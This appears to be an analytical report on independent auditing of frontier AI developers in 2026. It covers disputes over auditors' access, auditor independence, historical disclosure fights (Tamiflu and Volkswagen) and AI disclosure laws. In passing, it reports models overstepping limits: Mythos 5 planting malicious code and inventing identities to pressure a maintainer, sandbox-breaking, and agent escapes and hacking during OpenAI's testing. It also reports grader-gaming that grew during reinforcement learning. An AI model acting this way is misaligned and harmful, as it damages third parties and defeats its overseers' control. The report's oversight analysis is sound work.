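| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Evidence about that run and its monitors |

Apollo plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on tests, internal use and detection. One large training run might be a reasonable starting point for the first report, but it could not support the second. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That prediction is most convincing for the claim about internal use.

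The agreement could easily lead to such a quarrel, because it limited access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods but left the parties to fill in the details. In its November announcement, OpenAI had promised Apollo selected public and unreleased models, and METR the largest reinforcement learning run. Chen's reply described the material that METR was due to get. OpenAI may have decided it was simpler to prepare one set of records for both auditors. That would be understandable, but the auditors have different questions to answer.

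Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI was protecting a secret, avoiding an unfavourable finding or saving its engineers some work. Apollo could find out more by asking for a specific item, such as a month of flagged behaviour from internal use, and offering to read it on OpenAI's premises, an arrangement OpenAI has already accepted for other records. OpenAI would then have to either agree, which would settle part of the dispute, or give a reason for refusing, and Apollo could report the refusal.

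Meinke's public complaint was risky because OpenAI can make an auditor's remaining months unpleasant without breaking the agreement, and Chen's annoyance suggests that the complaint did some damage. But an auditor who waits until the final report to mention a narrow scope loses the chance to widen it. In August, the auditors at OpenAI got more data after pointing out gaps in private drafts. Apollo complained publicly, though it may have tried privately first. As of December 5, the talks were continuing, and nobody had announced a date for Apollo's final report. OpenAI's other three auditors had not publicly taken Apollo's side, and either declined to comment or did not respond.

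### What the standards achieved

The terms auditors won resemble some of the demands in the Forum's letter. In the summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions of their monitoring review. By November, Transluce and Apollo could explain how redactions had affected their conclusions. Transluce can speak directly to a board committee, which was one of the letter's demands, and will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work. OpenAI also chose several auditors with different specialities.

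The auditors got less of what they wanted on access. Anthropic gave METR most of what the letter asks for, but OpenAI gave nobody the access of a senior employee. OpenAI had stronger reasons than most developers to grant that access, because its chief executive had promised it and its closest rival had already granted it. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

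OpenAI said instead that its programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does, but points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. A developer with several public commitments can choose to be judged by the vaguest one. Auditors who want to cite a promise should press for details soon after it is made, while the developer is still getting credit for it. "Employee-like" access, for example, does not specify which employees. The Forum's version is easier to check because it specifies the access of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments.

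OpenAI's reply that no standards existed also needs qualifying, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier. OpenAI may have meant that the industry had not agreed on any, which is true, and a standard that only one side has endorsed is weak. Developers gave way mostly where they had little to lose. A right to report refusals does little harm to a developer that does not plan to refuse much, whereas full access creates a risk of leaks throughout the audit.

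The letter seems to have achieved least on its demand for protection from retaliation. Transluce's published terms include no protection from lawsuits and no guarantee that OpenAI will invite it back. They mention only an intention to carry out a larger assessment in early 2027, and the details are still undecided. An auditor that expects a second, better contract has a reason to avoid displeasing the company during the first.

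It is also uncertain how much of the progress the standards caused. The developers were also facing lawsuits, congressional letters and public alarm, and might have offered similar terms without the standards. The strongest sign of the standards' influence is that several contract terms address the same points, but experienced auditors would probably have asked for those terms anyway.

### Whether the auditors are independent

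Some critics doubt the auditors as well as the terms they work under. Developers choose who audits them, and OpenAI approves the individual members of Transluce's team, although Transluce says this is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now leads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that auditors have privileged access and "know that it comes at a cost".

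Auditors' financial ties to developers are one source of concern. The first embedded auditor Anthropic announced was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Anthropic pays Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic admitted at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. The Forum's letter rules out fees only if they depend on the findings, but it also opposes other significant business between auditor and developer, and Accenture helps to sell Anthropic's tools. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, and called independence critical. Goodfire has a different kind of tie, to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire declined, which is some evidence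 of independence, but a company that has received one such offer may hope for another.

The nonprofits take no fees for this work, but they belong to the same small community as the developers. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother Dario. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research into preventing models from scheming, so in its pilot it may have to judge methods it helped test. Staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio also signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, so developers could call the letter self-interested, and they could say the same of AEF-1.

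The auditors can point to their published work in reply. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and found in November that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating. Apollo, working with OpenAI, reported an unwelcome finding that models could increasingly favour what their grader wanted over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued. Neither organisation appeared to let friends in the industry dictate its conclusions. This is only a partial answer, because readers can't see the findings that an auditor softened or never pursued, and METR has admitted that concern for working relationships affected what it published.

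Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave very few people able to do the work, since the developers employ many of the people who understand these models. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which help with ties that are easy to list, such as shares or a recent job, but less with friendships or the wish to be invited back. The Forum's call for several auditors at each company is more promising, if the auditors have different backers and can disagree in public. A government institute or university team that expects no future work from OpenAI might ask Apollo's questions more bluntly, though it would first have to persuade OpenAI to let it in.

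## Cases of outright refusal and how they ended

OpenAI had given Apollo access, so Apollo could at least argue over the terms. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute lost early access to one of Anthropic's models altogether, and the objection seems to have come from the US government. Two older refusals, by the drug company Roche and the carmaker Volkswagen, ended long ago, so we can see what each company was withholding and why it stopped.

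### The British institute and the American objection

The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. For a while it did very well without that power. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), in April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, for safety testing.

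On September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release tests. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, then told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the US had the model.

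The institute still had some access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. British testers could therefore query Fable like any other customer. But they could not study what the model would do for an attacker who had got past Fable's safeguards, which is much of what a security institute wants to know.

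On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were anonymous, but a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

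| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter | Confirmed |
| Anthropic left it out because the US government asked | Anthropic's remark about working with the government; it gave the institute no explanation | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| The White House asked for later models to be held back | Unnamed American and British officials | Well sourced, but the White House did not comment |
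| OpenAI complied | OpenAI declined to comment | Unknown |
| The US dropped the request | A newspaper report, then a British minister's speech | Confirmed by Britain only |

The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11 and credited lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. His announcement was weak evidence of a reversal, because the reported request had concerned Anthropic and OpenAI.

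Better proof came in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the institute was one of three outside groups that had tested the underlying model before its release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that on December 1 the institute also published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had solved the institute's hardest simulated cyberattack in just over five hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days.

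Anthropic had a possible motive of its own for leaving the institute out. In July, during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an account of this, and Anthropic may have wanted to prevent another. But it still gave American testers access to Mythos 5.1. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on September 9 Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to a group that had just reviewed the hacking incident at OpenAI. In October, Anthropic and the institute published a joint review of the July incident, which Kumari describes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic also let the institute test its next Mythos model once the American objection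 was gone, though it would probably have found another excuse if it had been trying to avoid scrutiny.

### What to offer when a third party objects

The institute had to satisfy the White House, which reportedly wanted to secure American systems against a new model before foreign partners received it. Most of the terms that auditors offer developers are useless in this case. On-site review and cooling-off periods protect Anthropic's secrets, which were apparently not the problem. Anthropic executive Teresa Carlson said in September that the company's goal was for the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, to have all its tools (FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*).

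That interest is about timing, so the obvious offer is for British testers to go second, with a deadline for the Americans to finish. The institute published its findings on the original Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, so British testers could still do useful work if the Americans finished even a week or two before release. American policy provides some basis for this arrangement. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a June 2026 executive order that gives the US government the first look at certain models, ahead of any other "trusted partner". An ally could argue that the order delays its access but doesn't rule it out.

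The institute could also propose testing alongside its American counterpart. The two bodies jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024, and a Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, according to the blog of the British institute, AISI. A joint test would let American officials watch what happens to the model. But the American body might then have a say over publication, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported in June that the American body's freedom to share findings with the public was in doubt. AISI would need a written right to publish before it agreed to a joint test.

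A third offer is better security. If American officials feared that a model might leak or escape during testing, the July incident would have given them a reason. On October 1 the institute described changes it had made to protect its tests and admitted that work remained. Nobody has said whether the White House asked for these changes or noticed them.

Any such offer involves guesswork, because the White House has kept its framework for testing advanced models private. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only the participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear which foreign partners would qualify for early access. An auditor can't show that it meets conditions it hasn't read, but it can ask the developer, which presumably has read them, which ones it fails.

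It is unclear why the Americans changed their minds. Narayan credited talks with ministers and executives around a gathering hosted by King Charles, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but he had reason to favour an explanation that credited British diplomacy. Britain also had something to trade. The Star puts the institute's backing at £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. But the administration might have reversed itself again without any lobbying. It had imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June and removed them within weeks, which Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called volatile. Narayan didn't claim that the arrangement was permanent, and said that a country relying on someone else's technology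 has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A nonprofit auditor in the same position can't call a summit as a government can. Its best hope is to persuade a government that wants the results to ask for them on its behalf.

### Roche and the Tamiflu trials

Tamiflu is Roche's brand name for oseltamivir, an influenza drug that governments stockpiled in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it, according to a 2014 report by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. Governments bought it partly because they believed it prevented serious complications as well as shortening the illness. The main evidence was a 2003 paper by Kaiser and colleagues in the *Archives of Internal Medicine*, which pooled ten trials funded by Roche. It reported 55% fewer chest complications needing antibiotics and 59% fewer hospital admissions. Eight of the ten trials had never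 appeared in full in a journal.

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, relied on the Kaiser paper in its 2006 review. In July 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the Cochrane reviewers had not seen most of the trials the paper was based on. Tom Jefferson, who led the review, asked Kaiser's team for the data, and they referred him to Roche.

Jefferson's colleague Peter Doshi described what happened next in the BMJ, a medical journal. Roche offered data on condition that the reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement, with a clause that barred them from revealing that the agreement existed. Jefferson did not sign. Roche then said it could not help because another group was already doing a similar analysis. Roche could fairly say that the reviewers had turned down its first offer, but the clause would have stopped them from telling readers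 even the basic terms on which they had seen the evidence.

On December 8, 2009, the BMJ published an updated review, which left out the eight trials and no longer concluded that Tamiflu prevented complications. At the same time, the journal published its joint investigation with Channel 4 News. The publicity quickly led Roche to promise to make full study reports available within days. The reviewers received about 3,200 pages, which contained only the first part of each of the ten reports.

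Roche kept finding new reasons to refuse. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, a 2012 paper in *PLoS Medicine* by Doshi, Jefferson and Chris Del Mar, lists them, including that the reviewers already had all the detail they needed and that assessing medicines was a job for regulators. Roche would not have needed these reasons if the existence of a rival analysis had been the real obstacle. The appeal to regulators was also awkward, because the US Food and Drug Administration had seen far more of the data than the public had, and the American label stated that Tamiflu had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications.

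The Tamiflu reviewers eventually got around Roche's refusal by obtaining documents from regulators. The European Medicines Agency held copies of many of the reports, but for years it too refused to release documents of this kind, citing companies' commercial interests. In 2007, two Danish researchers, Peter Gøtzsche and Anders Jørgensen, asked it for trial reports on two slimming drugs. They complained to the European Ombudsman, whose staff inspected the documents and found no commercial secrets in them. The agency changed its policy in 2010 and sent the Tamiflu reviewers about 25,000 pages in 2011.

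Some reports were still missing or incomplete. In October 2012 the BMJ's editor, Fiona Godlee, wrote an open letter to a member of Roche's board, and the journal began publishing the correspondence between the reviewers and the company. In February 2013 GlaxoSmithKline, which made the competing drug Relenza, joined a campaign for the release of all trial results. That April, about three and a half years after Jefferson's first request, Roche agreed to hand over reports on 74 trials, edited to protect patients and legitimate commercial interests.

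No one can separate the effects of the publicity, the regulator and the rival, but refusing had clearly become less worthwhile for Roche. Each document the European agency released left the company with less to protect, and the BMJ kept embarrassing it.

The full reports changed the conclusions. In April 2014 Cochrane published a new review based on 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. In adults the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, and the reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer people on the drug had pneumonia, but the effect was not significant in the trials that used a detailed form to diagnose it. Nausea and vomiting were more common with the drug.

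Roche may have refused in order to protect itself from an unfavorable finding, as it appears, or its managers may have sincerely thought that the data supported them and that hostile reviewers would misrepresent it. The refusals alone could not show what was in the files. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues published an analysis of individual patients' records in *The Lancet*, with indirect funding from Roche, and found fewer complications and hospital admissions among treated patients who actually had influenza. Specialists still disagree about which analysis to believe.

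### Volkswagen's explanations

Volkswagen, whose diesel cars cut their emissions when they recognised an official test, refused disclosure by giving false answers to every question rather than by declining to answer.

The first solid evidence came from researchers who needed nothing from Volkswagen. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust gases from three diesel cars on American roads. Their report of May 2014 found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California laboratory.

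According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 18, 2015, Volkswagen spent about a year blaming the high emissions readings on technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. California's air regulator then tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found only a limited improvement. It also examined Volkswagen's other explanations, and none accounted for the readings.

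Volkswagen's recall was a clear test of a stated reason. The company blamed its cars' high emissions on a fault, regulators let it repair the fault, and the emissions stayed high. The recall was also misleading as a sign of good faith. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, the company used the recall update to make the cars better at recognising a test, by having them check the angle of the steering wheel.

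Getting Volkswagen to admit the cheating took pressure as well as better evidence. The company needed new certificates to sell its 2016 diesel models in the United States, and regulators made clear that they would not issue any until it explained the emissions. On August 19, 2015, an employee told the California regulator, against his superiors' instructions, that the cars behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on September 3, nearly 16 months after the university's report.

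By then Volkswagen was losing its next year of American diesel sales by staying silent. Silence also protected it less and less, because regulators were already examining the cars closely enough that they might have found the software themselves. Confessing still led to $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in 2017, on top of a settlement with car owners and regulators the year before worth up to $14.7 billion. A confidentiality agreement would not have helped, because although the engine software contained commercial secrets, what Volkswagen was hiding was the offence itself.

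### Why AI developers are harder to move

In both older cases, somebody could get the crucial evidence without the company's consent. Anyone can hire a car and test it, and drug companies have to give trial reports to regulators, who are subject to laws on access to documents. An auditor can likewise test a released AI model without the developer's permission, but not a model that the developer uses only internally, and often no public office holds a copy of that model's test records.

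The university engineers also had a legal limit to compare their readings with, so they didn't have to argue about whether emitting 35 times the permitted amount was bad. AI auditors rarely have such a limit. Volkswagen finally gave way because it needed a yearly certificate to keep selling its cars, and AI developers don't need one to keep selling their models. In the British case, the government with the most power over the developers was the one objecting.

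Delay is another difficulty. The reviewers' conclusions about Tamiflu came late but were usable because the drug was still on sale in 2014. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced Mythos 5.1 after about ten weeks. A developer that can delay disclosure for three months may never have to disclose anything about the model an auditor asked about, though the auditor could still learn from the same records how carefully the company makes decisions.

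AI developers also have more genuine trade secrets. A clinical trial report does little to help a rival copy a drug, which patents protect anyway, but a description of a training method could save a competitor months of work. An auditor who has read about Roche and Volkswagen may be too quick to assume that a developer citing trade secrets is covering something up.

### The refusals that lasted

These cases are famous partly because the refusals failed. If Roche had held out, there would be no revised conclusions, and if nobody had driven the Volkswagens with measuring equipment, there would have been no scandal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 of every 100 refusals eventually fail, and that 8 of those 10 become well known, along with 2 of the 90 that hold. Then 8 of the 10 well-known cases end in disclosure, even though only a tenth of all refusals do. Anyone who collects case histories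 faces this selection problem.

The tally also depends on when the cases are counted. In the summer of 2012, after nearly three years of letters, Tamiflu would have counted as a partial failure. Jefferson's team had unusual advantages too, including a leading medical journal willing to campaign for them and members willing to spend years on one drug.

A fairer estimate needs a list of requests drawn up before anyone knows the answers. Jelte Wicherts and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam made such a list unintentionally in 2005, when they wanted to reanalyse the data behind 141 recent psychology papers. Most of the papers' authors had no trade secrets or shareholders, and all had signed a statement agreeing to share their data for this sort of checking. Wicherts and his colleagues explained their aims, promised in writing not to pass the data on, and sent more than 400 emails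 over six months. They reported in *American Psychologist* in 2006 that they had obtained 64 of the 249 data sets, or about a quarter.

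## Information obtained without the developer's agreement

Wicherts and his colleagues could not make the other psychologists hand over their data. When an AI developer refuses an auditor, a government can still demand the information, an employee can reveal it, and anybody can test a product that is already on sale. These routes matter most when the developer is protecting itself from a finding, because an offer of confidentiality is then unlikely to help. Of these routes, the auditor controls only the testing, which reveals the least about what happens inside the company.

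### What the laws make developers disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

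New York and Illinois have adopted most of this, with shorter deadlines. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 sets the same deadline, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The EU's AI Act differs in letting the European Commission ask a developer for more than the standard documents.

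| Law | Incident reports | Other disclosures | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | To the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Public framework and risk summaries; confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | To an office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Nearly the same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
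| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | To the emergency management agency and the attorney general, within 72 hours | Public framework; summaries of risks from internal use; a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Fines, with a separate limit for later violations |
| EU AI Act (Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026) | Serious incidents, to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities | Records of safety tests; whatever else the Commission needs to check compliance; access to the model | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

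A developer with real secrets can comply with all of these laws. In California and New York, it may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This description resembles a statement of limits, except that the developer writes it.

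The American penalties are small. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a similar cut in New York, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A developer with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in $1 million in about half an hour, and could owe the EU $600 million. If a bad finding would cost a developer more than a few million dollars, only the European penalty is large enough to make withholding it a clear mistake.

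The state laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. In California and New York, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack.

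### What an auditor can do with these laws

Most of what developers have to report goes to officials and is not made public. California and New York exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risks from their public records laws, so the kind of request that worked on Dutch municipalities would not obtain them. California's office will give legislators anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York's will do so from 2028.

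Auditors can't sue to enforce these laws. In California only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and New York's act creates no private right to sue. Any member of the public can report a critical safety incident in either state, but officials have to review only the reports that developers send.

The published framework is more useful to an auditor, because a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have an outside test done before each release, but its report on a new model mentions none. An auditor can send both documents to the attorney general without having seen anything confidential. The Midas Project made this kind of complaint about OpenAI's missing risk assessments.

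From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the part of the law on frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). DLA Piper also says the auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026) adds that the developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days. But the audit checks whether a developer kept its promises, so a developer that promised little can pass easily.

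The EU's powers come closest to what auditors want. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, including access to the source code. A developer that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access can face the maximum fine.

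The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. In principle, it could appoint a nonprofit that a developer had turned away, which would give the nonprofit legal authority. A nonprofit can also bring evidence to the Commission's panel of independent scientists, whose formal alert is one of the grounds for opening an evaluation.

### How governments used their powers in late 2026

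California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on November 16, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state said this was more than OpenAI had publicly disclosed or outside researchers had found. The outside investigators OpenAI invited in August had permission to examine only one incident.

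The number is hard to interpret. OpenAI did the counting, and a loss of control might mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page or broke into another company. IBTimes UK warns that the number does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California said that OpenAI had otherwise given it little information, and accused the company of stonewalling. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. No court has ruled on the allegations.

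California accuses OpenAI of violating the state's unfair competition law, which covers misleading statements to customers, and of creating a public nuisance. Neither claim is under SB 53. The state is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be at most $200,000, but it could be far more if the court counted misleading statements instead. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

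The lawsuit may reveal more than the subpoena did, since each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. That often takes years, and judges can keep commercial documents sealed. Auditors should still watch the court file, because a complaint is public even when the reports it relies on are not. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that several other attorneys general are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models.

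The European Commission worked at about the same speed. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and had their replies by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* adds that the October requests also covered outside evaluation.

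The Commission has not published the replies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could begin in December or January, though a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The Commission's main legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the European market. If judges reject this argument, the Commission may struggle to get information about unreleased models, which are also the hardest for auditors to reach.

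The New York City Council has much less power over AI developers, but its speaker, Julie Menin, got four of them to agree to attend a hearing on October 5. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta confirmed that they would attend after she threatened them with subpoenas, according to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February and now makes the Grok models, received a subpoena. It replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* reports.

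The council then said it would ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and two days later SpaceX agreed to testify, according to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*. On October 16 the company's head of global government affairs answered questions by video. Menin called the answers completely unsatisfactory and not credible, according to El Diario NY's *Nueva York exige respuestas claras a SpaceX* (2026). xAI had ignored the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire earlier in the year, so the subpoena got a response where a voluntary request had not, but it could not make that response informative.

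### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan bill in Congress would give auditors many of the rights they now have to negotiate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply its strictest rules to developers that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. The developer could impose only security rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

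At least every six months, the auditor would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the department's copy. The auditor would be legally required to describe in the report any material limit on its access. If an attorney general thought the developer had redacted too much from the public version, the department would have 30 days to review the redactions and could read the full text. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day.

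The bill also counts any loss of control over a model as a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt. If it had been law, OpenAI might have had to report most of its 80 cases within 72 hours of learning about them.

The bill does not seem to have moved since July 23, when its sponsors introduced it and the House sent it to two committees. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action, and in mid-November Reuters still described such a law as something legislators were debating. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

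OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but has not endorsed the rest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer that already pays for audits has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same.

### What employees can safely reveal

An employee can tell an auditor that a document exists, which is often what the auditor most needs to know. In June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter about how hard it was to speak out. Sherry explains in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that, under broad confidentiality agreements, staff who did so risked losing shares they had already earned. The signers wanted companies to stop banning criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, allow open debate that protected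 trade secrets, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

SB 53 bars developers in California from punishing a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the act. If a fired employee shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois has its own whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

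The Californian protection has gaps:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Others have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
- Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed.
- The danger has to be catastrophic, so a report that a safety test was badly run might not qualify.
- Outside auditors and journalists are not on the list of people whom an employee may tell.

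US federal trade secret law protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but not someone who reveals it to an auditor. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, is broader. It covers contractors and sometimes protects people who go public after the authorities have failed to act, but it is little help to staff in San Francisco.

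An auditor should therefore be careful about seeking out leaks. If it encourages an employee to break a confidentiality agreement, the developer could sue them both, and the auditor's other clients would have good reason to deny it access. It can safely tell employees which officials they are allowed to contact. It can also tell those officials what to ask for, so that they understand the subject when an employee comes forward.

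Former employees can be especially useful when a company has to testify. Devin Kim, one of the first employees of SpaceX's AI business, told the New York council that the company had considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. This gave the council more to compare with the company's account of its priorities. SpaceX's representative avoided questions about Kim's dismissal.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

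The risk to employees became clearer in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied sharing any, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang warned that colleagues who worked closely with outside groups could be next, but did not describe a conversation like Balesni's.

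OpenAI's research leaders repeated that the three fired researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal. Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their open letter. The leaders said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors, and declined to discuss details because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

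Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has evidence of a real leak that it cannot publish without making the leak worse, or whether it used a vague rule to remove people who had been too open with auditors. Its decision to go ahead with the METR pilot in November is some evidence against Balesni's fear that it would use the firings as an excuse to cut METR off.

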